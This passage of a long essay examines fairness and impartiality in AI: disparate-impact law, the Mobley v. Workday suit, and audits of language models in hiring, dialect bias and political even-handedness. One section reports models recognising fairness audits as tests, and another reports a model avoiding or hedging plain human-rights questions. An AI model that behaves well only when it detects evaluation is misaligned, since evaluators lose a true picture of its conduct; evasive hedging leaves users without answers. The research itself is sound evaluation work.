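Some of the ten models the researchers tested had almost perfect scores on established fairness tests but did much worse on the new questions. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not reliably better difference awareness. Instructing a model to avoid bias, a common remedy, often made it worse at noticing differences that mattered. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the results still show that a high score on a test that rewards identical answers can hide a fault. The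 questions about facts provide better evidence than those about values, because a model that gives the "wrong" answer about which insult is worse may simply disagree with the researchers.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in American law

American employment law contains both ideas of impartiality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Such treatment is called direct discrimination, or disparate treatment, and business necessity is not a defence to it.

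The Supreme Court added indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts the case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). For certain jobs, Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often, and neither had a significant connection with doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

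A disparate-impact case that goes to trial has three steps. Suppose a call centre uses an online test that 600 of 1,000 White applicants pass, but only 300 of 1,000 Black applicants do. First, the rejected applicants must show that the test causes the gap. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines that treat it as a warning sign when a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here it is half. Second, the employer must show that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", for example with evidence that people who score higher handle calls better. Third, if the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective method with a smaller gap, such as a practice call.

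The two prohibitions can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates did better than the others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself racial discrimination, because the city did not have a strong basis in evidence to believe it would have lost such a claim.

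### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, later asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions, as the agency interpreted them, were constitutional. The Office answered on 9 June 2026 that they were not.

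The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and has never guaranteed equal results. Nearly every hiring method produces a gap between some groups, so an employer who may be liable for any such gap is under pressure to watch the racial balance of its workforce and adjust it, as New Haven did. Since the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not push employers to do so. The Office concludes that a gap in results can matter only for detecting practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination.

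The Office would change each step of a case. Applicants would need strong proof that a particular practice caused the gap. Employers would only have to show that the practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The applicants would then have to prove that an alternative was just as effective, taking its cost into account, and they would lose if this was reasonably debatable. The call centre would probably win without any evidence about how its staff handle calls, whereas the 1978 guidelines would have called for a formal study with 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation.

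According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), Lucas said the opinion would clarify the constitutional limits of disparate impact. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

Critics reply that Congress chose the word "necessity," which is an odd word for something merely convenient. *Griggs* is also hard for the Office to explain, because the employer lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the risk of such intent was serious, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but it isn't the reason the Supreme Court gave. *Ricci* can support the critics too, since under it employers already can't throw out a test merely because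 of a racial gap. The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited voting-rights claims in a similar way. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, compared the new burden to requiring evidence of discriminatory intent.

The Office's argument matters greatly for AI because a law that treats a gap only as evidence of bad intent will mostly miss the biases that systems pick up from data without anyone intending them.

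The Office's position would also restrict careful developers, because it treats even a racially neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The employer discussed earlier who rated staff by punctuality might find that immigrants scored badly and switch to a measure of the whole job. The change should be lawful if the employer made it because punctuality measured the job poorly, but it might not be if the reason was the gap in scores, even though the new software would be identical. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many such changes are not discrimination, because nobody has a right to keep the benefit of a faulty measure. This seems a better account of the employer's case, but it doesn't justify making a good measure worse to change the balance between groups.

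The opinion directs the executive branch but has not changed the law, as the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) pointed out. Judges can disagree with it, private applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, and states can enforce their own statutes. The Office also did not address age discrimination, which falls under a separate Act. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) therefore warned employers that the opinion is not "a free pass" to stop monitoring their selection tools.

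### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent American lawsuit over AI in hiring depends on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12.55 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

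Workday replied that the laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), agreed that Workday was not an employment agency but let the case continue, because the statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer. If employers had given Workday the task of rejecting or advancing applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent, even though software performed the task.

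The court also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers who buy the tool do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable. This is a strong argument for the court's theory, and it matches the division of responsibility suggested earlier, in which each party answers for what it can know and change.

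Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining case concerns the effects of its hiring tools. Three more plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the suit now also alleges sex discrimination. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin ruled against it, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal before the case was over.

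Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026. She let the claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, the company can be held liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not liable. Lin allowed one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to argue that the tools inferred her health from information such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and struck out a theory that treated Workday as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added both without permission.

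As part of its defence, Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the job's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This would be a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination, but not to a claim about the tools' effects, since removing an attribute leaves its proxies in place.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. If so, leaving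 age out of the data makes it harder to prove discrimination as well as harder to discriminate.

Workday also says that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because most applicants get one of those outcomes from any employer. The plaintiffs cite testimony that in 2024 employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. A better test would compare how often each group succeeded at the two kinds of employer. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

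### Indirect discrimination in European law

European law also prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, but places the burden of justification differently from the Office of Legal Counsel. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, explains the rule under the European Convention on Human Rights, and EU law has a very similar one. Regardless of intent, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has an objective justification, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

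Under the EU's equality directives the means must be "appropriate and necessary". If the call centre could replace its test with a practice call at little extra cost, it would have trouble showing that the test was necessary, and showing that it was convenient would not be enough. EU law on indirect discrimination also covers an AI system that nobody intended to be biased, because it is not regarded as a way of catching employers who secretly meant to discriminate.

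The weakness is in enforcement. As Zuiderveen Borgesius observes, a customer automatically refused on a bank's website can't see why, or whether the bank refuses women more often than men. The bank may not know either. The proportionality test is also open-ended, so companies often can't tell in advance whether a practice is lawful. The American plaintiffs face a less certain legal standard, but they have at least obtained data from Workday through the courts.

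### When a proxy counts as the protected attribute

Under EU law, a company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it was proportionate, but it can justify direct discrimination only in a few cases specified by statute. The defences available to a company therefore depend on whether using a proxy counts as using the attribute itself. Mobley's résumé is a good test because it lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and that line gives information about his race, sex and age.

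One answer is that a proxy counts as the attribute if someone chose it because the two are connected, as when a lender uses postcodes to avoid lending to an ethnic group. In *CHEZ* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that put meters 6 or 7 metres up on poles in a mainly Roma district, but at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Looking at motive works well for people, but a hiring model that marks down Morehouse graduates because past managers rejected them has no motive.

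A second answer depends on whether the proxy and the attribute can be separated. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of pensionable age swim free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council had only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the rule relied on an age that differed by sex. The EU's Court of Justice likewise treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth used cases like these to argue that some biased software discriminates directly, without anyone intending it.

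On this view, marking down Morehouse graduates comes close to direct discrimination against men, since the college admits only men. It is slightly further from direct discrimination by race, because a few graduates are not Black. The weakness of requiring an exact match is that it would be strange if those few graduates made a great moral difference to Mobley's case. Postcodes almost never match a group exactly, so using them would rarely count as direct discrimination.

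Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a third answer in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). In their view, using a proxy is proxy discrimination if it predicts the outcome at least partly because it reveals membership of a protected group. In the earlier example of the company whose managers favoured group Y, an applicant's district was useful to the model only because it indicated the applicant's group. Height in basketball is different because it predicts skill even among people of the same sex.

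This test suits machine learning because it requires neither a motive nor an exact match, and it suggests a remedy. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011 that developers include the protected attribute in training, then assign everyone the attribute's average value when the model makes predictions, so that the finished model ignores group membership. In the example, the model would attribute the whole difference in hiring to group and none to district, and would then give every applicant the same score. The remedy requires data on the attribute, which the plaintiffs' expert apparently lacked for age, and it doesn't correct every unfair pattern. Wealth predicts repayment among both Black and White borrowers, so wealth would keep most of its weight in the model even if past discrimination explained much of the gap in wealth between the two groups.

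In *What's Sex Got to Do With Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenge the idea that a proxy is separate from the attribute. They argue that being a woman, or being Black, partly consists of the social facts that computer scientists treat as its effects. On this view, attending Morehouse is part of what it is to be a Black man in America, rather than a clue to a hidden trait, and a developer can't remove race from a résumé and keep the rest. This explains why marking Mobley down for his college seems so close to marking him down for his race. It helps a judge less, because if nearly everything about people's lives is part of their race or sex, the judge still has to decide which of those facts an employer may use.

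Hughes's disability claim is easier to assess with Prince and Schwarcz's test than with the others. A résumé gap caused by cancer treatment looks the same as one caused by a long trip, so the match between gaps and disability is poor, and Workday may have had no discriminatory motive. If the tool lowered her score because such gaps often indicate illness, it would have used the gap as a sign of disability. If it lowered her score because people who have been away from a job for a year need retraining, whatever the reason, it would have measured something an employer may care about. The employer would then have to show that the need for retraining justified the disadvantage to people who had been ill.

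## What tests of language models in hiring find

The plaintiffs in the Workday case had to go to court to get data on how the company's tools treat applicants. Language models are easier to examine, because anyone can send one invented applications and compare its answers. Most researchers do this with a paired audit, in which they submit applications that are identical except for one detail that signals a protected attribute, usually the applicant's name.

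### Field experiments on employers

Economists developed the method to test people. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Some had names common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Employers called back roughly 9.7 per cent of the applicants with White names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black names.

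Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger experiment in 2022, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap they found as 2.1 points in favour of White names, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports it as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Audits of AI use these experiments as the human baseline.

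### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues had 14 language models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, act as employers. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one candidate at a time, along with the company, job title and location, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview.

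The gap depends only on the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two more leaned the same way, but too weakly to survive a correction for testing 14 models at once, and four had no significant gap. For gender, the researchers compared 48,048 pairs in each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten of the others favoured women, and two had no significant gap. These are the results for half of the models:

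| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Black–White pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | not significant | 5.80 for women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women | 15.2% |
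| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | not significant | not significant | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women | 5.9% |

A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of candidates, so a White name raised the chance of an interview by only about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the Boston and Chicago experiment. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25 per cent of candidates, which works out at about 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men. The ratio of those rates is 0.79, just below the four-fifths that American agencies treat as a warning sign.

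GPT-5.4-mini has the best averages, but it gave different answers in 1,775 of the Black–White pairs. Only the White name succeeded in 871, and only the Black name in 904. Some of these differences may be noise because, as Keita and colleagues note, the setting Gao and colleagues used to make answers repeatable doesn't guarantee that they are. The model resembles Gert's umpire with the changing strike zone, who is impartial between the teams but bad at his job. An applicant who lost an interview because her name was Lakisha would find little comfort in knowing that an applicant named Emily had lost one because of hers.

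Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the reversal. They propose that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White names from its training text, that developers then overcorrected, and that better methods have since brought models closer to neutrality. They did not test this, which would require comparing models before and after post-training. OpenAI's three models in the table fit the explanation well, but others fit it less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model from 2023 in the audit, so the claim that older models favoured White names rests on it alone.

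### One model, opposite verdicts

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reached a different result in another large experiment on GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and names, and asked it to score each from 0 to 100. Compared with similar White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, Black women's chances of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. Comparing only Black with White candidates would have shown a gap of just 0.07 points in the scores, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

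The researchers later extended the experiment to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five favoured women and most marked down Black men.

GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The studies also used different résumés and instructions, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. A difference between versions of GPT-3.5 is unlikely to explain it.

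In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models from 2024 or earlier how qualified a candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Across all the models, women were 14 per cent more likely than identical men to get the job, but most models offered them less money. Two other studies, taken together, show a similar split for GPT-4o-mini. It accepted women more often in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average.

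Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each. All five estimated higher salaries for men, by 1 to 3 per cent. However, besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers described women with words such as "understanding" and men with phrases such as "technical lead", which an employer might reasonably consider relevant. When they varied the wording separately from the names and pronouns on 300 résumés, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, but a male name and pronouns did so in only four.

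One possible reason for the split between hiring and pay is that a salary estimate resembles a forecast. Women earn less on average, and a model that has learned this from its training text will predict lower salaries for them. Developers may also have paid more attention to hiring questions, which look more like tests for discrimination.

### Order, answer format and the wording of adverts

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit from November 2026, found little or no bias by name in newer models. It tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference to scores or shortlisting. In a parallel test with names common among White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, three of the models again showed no significant differences.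 The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. In one of these, the same surgeon's résumé received a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

The order of the résumés mattered far more. When the researchers asked which of two candidates was stronger, all four models chose the better candidate more often when that candidate came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the better candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first, so a weaker candidate could win just by being second. The form of the answer also mattered. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered the résumé's score from 72 to 59.5, but still shortlisted the candidate every time when it had to answer yes or no. A yes-or-no audit can therefore miss a bias that would appear in scores, because two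 candidates with different scores both get a yes if they are above the cut-off.

Other researchers have found similar effects of order. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women over men 54.8 per cent of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8 per cent of the time. A preference for a position can indirectly favour a group. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically and one ethnic group's surnames cluster near the end of the alphabet, a model that favours the last candidate will favour that group.

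Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question explains why audits disagree. They asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which may be a small real advantage or chance. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, at least as much as any group gained or lost.

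Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether models behave well only because they recognise a test. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the applicants' names, but also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the hobby and neighbourhood version, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore disguised the audit by having the models rank candidates of varying quality together. Only 2 per cent of the models' answers then mentioned such a test, and there was still no significant gap between names. This is the best evidence so far that leading models treat names about equally, although it is based on only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

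The wording of the advert can shift scores too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Women averaged 7.53 for adverts with words such as "collaborative" and 6.72 for adverts with words such as "competitive". Men's scores hardly changed. The researchers also compared adverts that welcomed under-represented groups with adverts that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". Scores for the "cultural fit" adverts were lower for everyone, but they fell by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for White candidates.

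Under the welcoming adverts, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. Under the "cultural fit" adverts, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. The "cultural fit" wording therefore seems mostly to have removed an advantage for Black candidates, an advantage Kitahara and Yamaguchi call "prosocial overcorrection". They describe the wording's effect as a penalty for candidates who are not White.

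Kitahara and Yamaguchi also found much larger gaps than Vohra and Ravikiran, probably in part because they stated each candidate's race outright instead of only changing the name. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones. Realistic detail in the instructions may matter as well. Karvonen and Marks, whom Keita and colleagues cite, found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates after adding such detail.

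### Dialect

Dialect, like a name, can indicate a person's background. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how language models respond to African American English. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of texts, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy", and asked what each writer was like. The texts never mentioned race.

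In one study, language models linked African American English to words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often for these speakers than for speakers of Standard American English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions when asked openly about African Americans, because their training on human feedback had hidden this bias.

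Those models are now old, but newer ones still show the bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated and less hireable. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent. Many of the individual differences were too small to be significant, but Llama 4 Maverick estimated a 22 per cent chance that a writer had been in prison when the text was in African American English, and zero when it was in standard English.

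In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent and less polite, and the difference grew when the models were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, the model that favoured Black names most strongly in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Anyone who tested it only with names would conclude that it favours Black applicants, but a Black applicant who wrote in dialect might well do worse than a White applicant.

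In Kondapally and colleagues' study, naming the dialect made the bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the same effect for German, and also reports that GPT-5 Mini strongly associated dialect speakers with being uneducated. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialects.

Employers can justify paying some attention to dialect. A company that needs someone to write formal letters may prefer an applicant who writes standard English, though most people would adjust their style for a job application, and tweets do not show that adjustment. The need for formal writing can justify judging that a text sounds unprofessional, but not inferring that the writer is unintelligent or has been in prison.

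### What paired audits miss

The audits described here measure a model's answers rather than who gets hired. VoxDev estimates that biases like those of GPT-3.5 could affect 150,000 Black men in the United States, assuming that employers would advance everyone who scored at least 80. Real employers write their own instructions, combine the model with other software, and have recruiters who may not follow its advice, so the effect on actual hiring could be smaller or larger than any audit suggests.

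Most paired audits also compare equally qualified candidates, although bias may depend on how qualified the candidates are. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé helped White applicants much more than Black ones. In a similar example for AI from Roy and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 for a software job. When the researchers removed two required qualifications from both résumés, Nadar scored 55 and Duraisamy 78. The surname Nadar belongs to the disadvantaged category in their data, but they also found cases in the opposite direction. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified candidate higher with a Black name than with no name, but did not do so for White or Hispanic names. An audit of strong résumés could miss biases that appear when an employer has to choose among imperfect applicants.

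Tests that change only the name on a résumé also miss indirect discrimination. A model that marks down anyone with a year-long gap in their work history will treat Emily and Lakisha alike if both résumés have the gap, so it will pass the audit even if the rule mostly excludes people who have been ill. Names are also a poor way to test for bias by age or disability. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which employers discriminated against older and disabled applicants at least as much as against ethnic minorities.

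An audit of one model cannot measure what happens when many employers use it. Suppose an applicant has an even chance with each of ten employers. If they decide independently, all ten will reject her about once in 1,000 times. If they all use the same model, with the same instructions and for similar jobs, all ten may reject her half the time. The average gap between groups could be zero in both cases. A prejudiced recruiter can keep an applicant out of one company, but a quirk in a widely used model could keep her out of most of an industry.

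### When the gap favours the disadvantaged group

Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black names no more acceptable than a preference for White ones, because both treat people unequally based on race. Gert's definition supports this view if partiality requires no motive, since a model that accepts more Black than White candidates with the same résumé is then partial in that respect, regardless of history. Title VII also protects White applicants and men.

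Others think the direction of a bias matters. An and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5's preference for women "has the potential to mitigate the gender bias" of human recruiters. If many employers favour men, a model that favours women could bring women's overall chances closer to men's. On Hellman's view of discrimination, rejecting Lakisha because of her name is also morally different from rejecting Emily because of hers. Rejecting Lakisha repeats a long history of treating Black people as inferior and adds to the harm they already suffer from past discrimination, while rejecting Emily usually does neither.

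The direction of the bias seems to affect how serious the wrong is, and especially whether it offends dignity. But it doesn't make the model impartial, and Emily still has a claim of fairness. Recruiters at another company might have favoured her, but that doesn't help her here. Nor does rejecting her help the Black applicant whom those recruiters ignored.

Even people who support giving disadvantaged groups an advantage have reason to object to doing it through a language model's preferences. An employer with such a policy can explain it, limit it and answer for it in court. As far as anyone has shown, nobody chose the size of these models' preferences, which range from zero to nearly 6 points and don't depend on how disadvantaged a particular applicant is. The preference may help Black women at the expense of Black men, as An and colleagues found, and switching models can reverse it. But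 once an employer learns of the preference and keeps using the model, the preference becomes the employer's own policy, and the employer owes rejected applicants a justification.

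## Impartiality between political and moral views

The Pontifical Academy for Life included "political or other opinion" among the grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate. In its plainest sense, this protects people who hold opinions. A bank, for example, must not refuse a woman a loan because of her sex or because she is a socialist. People also ask language models about politics, which raises the question of whether a model should be impartial between socialism and rival views too.

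Gert's definition can cover impartiality between political and moral views if the group is the people on each side of a dispute and the respect is how a model informs and helps them. But opposing views always differ in content, and one of them may be false, whereas an auditor studying hiring can give Emily and Lakisha the same résumé so that only their names differ. Even a short factual answer about politics mentions some facts and leaves out others, and it may have to choose between terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax".

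### Four standards and three questions

Developers and their critics use at least four standards of impartiality between views:

- Equal treatment of mirrored requests: a model helps one user argue for a policy as well as it helps another argue against it.
- Balance: each answer presents the main viewpoints.
- Refusal to take sides: the model gives no verdict of its own, or declines to answer.
- Accuracy: the model reports what the evidence supports, whichever side that favours.

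Three approaches to impartiality work well on a proposed wealth tax. A model can write equally good essays for and against the tax, set out both cases, and leave the verdict to the user. A fourth, accuracy, settles only part of the question. Evidence can help estimate how much money the tax would raise and how many rich people would move abroad, but it can't show how much growth a country should give up to become more equal.

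Whether the measles vaccine causes autism is a different kind of question, because large studies have found no link. Equal treatment would require the model to write equally persuasive essays for the true and false claims, or to write neither. Balance would lead to what *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls "both-sidesism", which makes a weak view look as credible as a strong one. Refusal would leave a worried parent without information that could protect a child. Only accuracy gives an acceptable answer here, though the model should explain it as patiently to a parent who distrusts vaccines as to one who doesn't.

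A model that balanced its answer on whether slavery was wrong by presenting the slaveholders' case as reasonable would demean the descendants of slaves, and one that refused to judge would be little better. A standard of accuracy supports saying that slavery was wrong only if moral claims can be true, which some philosophers deny. Developers can avoid that dispute by relying on consensus. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks the model to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", which excludes slavery today. But a model that followed the consensus of European governments in 1750 would have treated abolitionists as a fringe. Consensus is a practical guide to which questions are open, but slavery's wrongness doesn't depend on it.

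Models can also apply balance too widely. Fisher and colleagues wrote questions based on the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, one of which bans slavery, and decided that a model should simply answer them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. This is hardly compatible with the Rome Call, which takes its premises from the same Declaration and so cannot require impartiality on whether all people have equal dignity.

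A sensible policy therefore combines the standards. It requires accuracy about facts, balance on values that reasonable people dispute, and plain answers where there is no serious dispute. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which standard applies to a given question. Scientists have established that human activity is warming the climate, but whether to tax carbon also depends on values, and a user who asks about "climate change" may mean either.

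### How developers measure it

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation tests whether a model treats opposing political views equally. The model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example one that favours the Democrats' health-care policies and one that favours the Republicans'. Another model grades the two answers together. They count as even-handed if they are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

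Anthropic tested six models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Conditions were not quite equal, because Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 and Gemini did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. This shows that the grading was consistent, but both models could have missed the same biases.

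Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46 per cent of its answers. A model can therefore score very well on equal treatment while most of its answers present one side. One-sided answers are reasonable when users have asked for a persuasive essay, but the main score doesn't measure balance.

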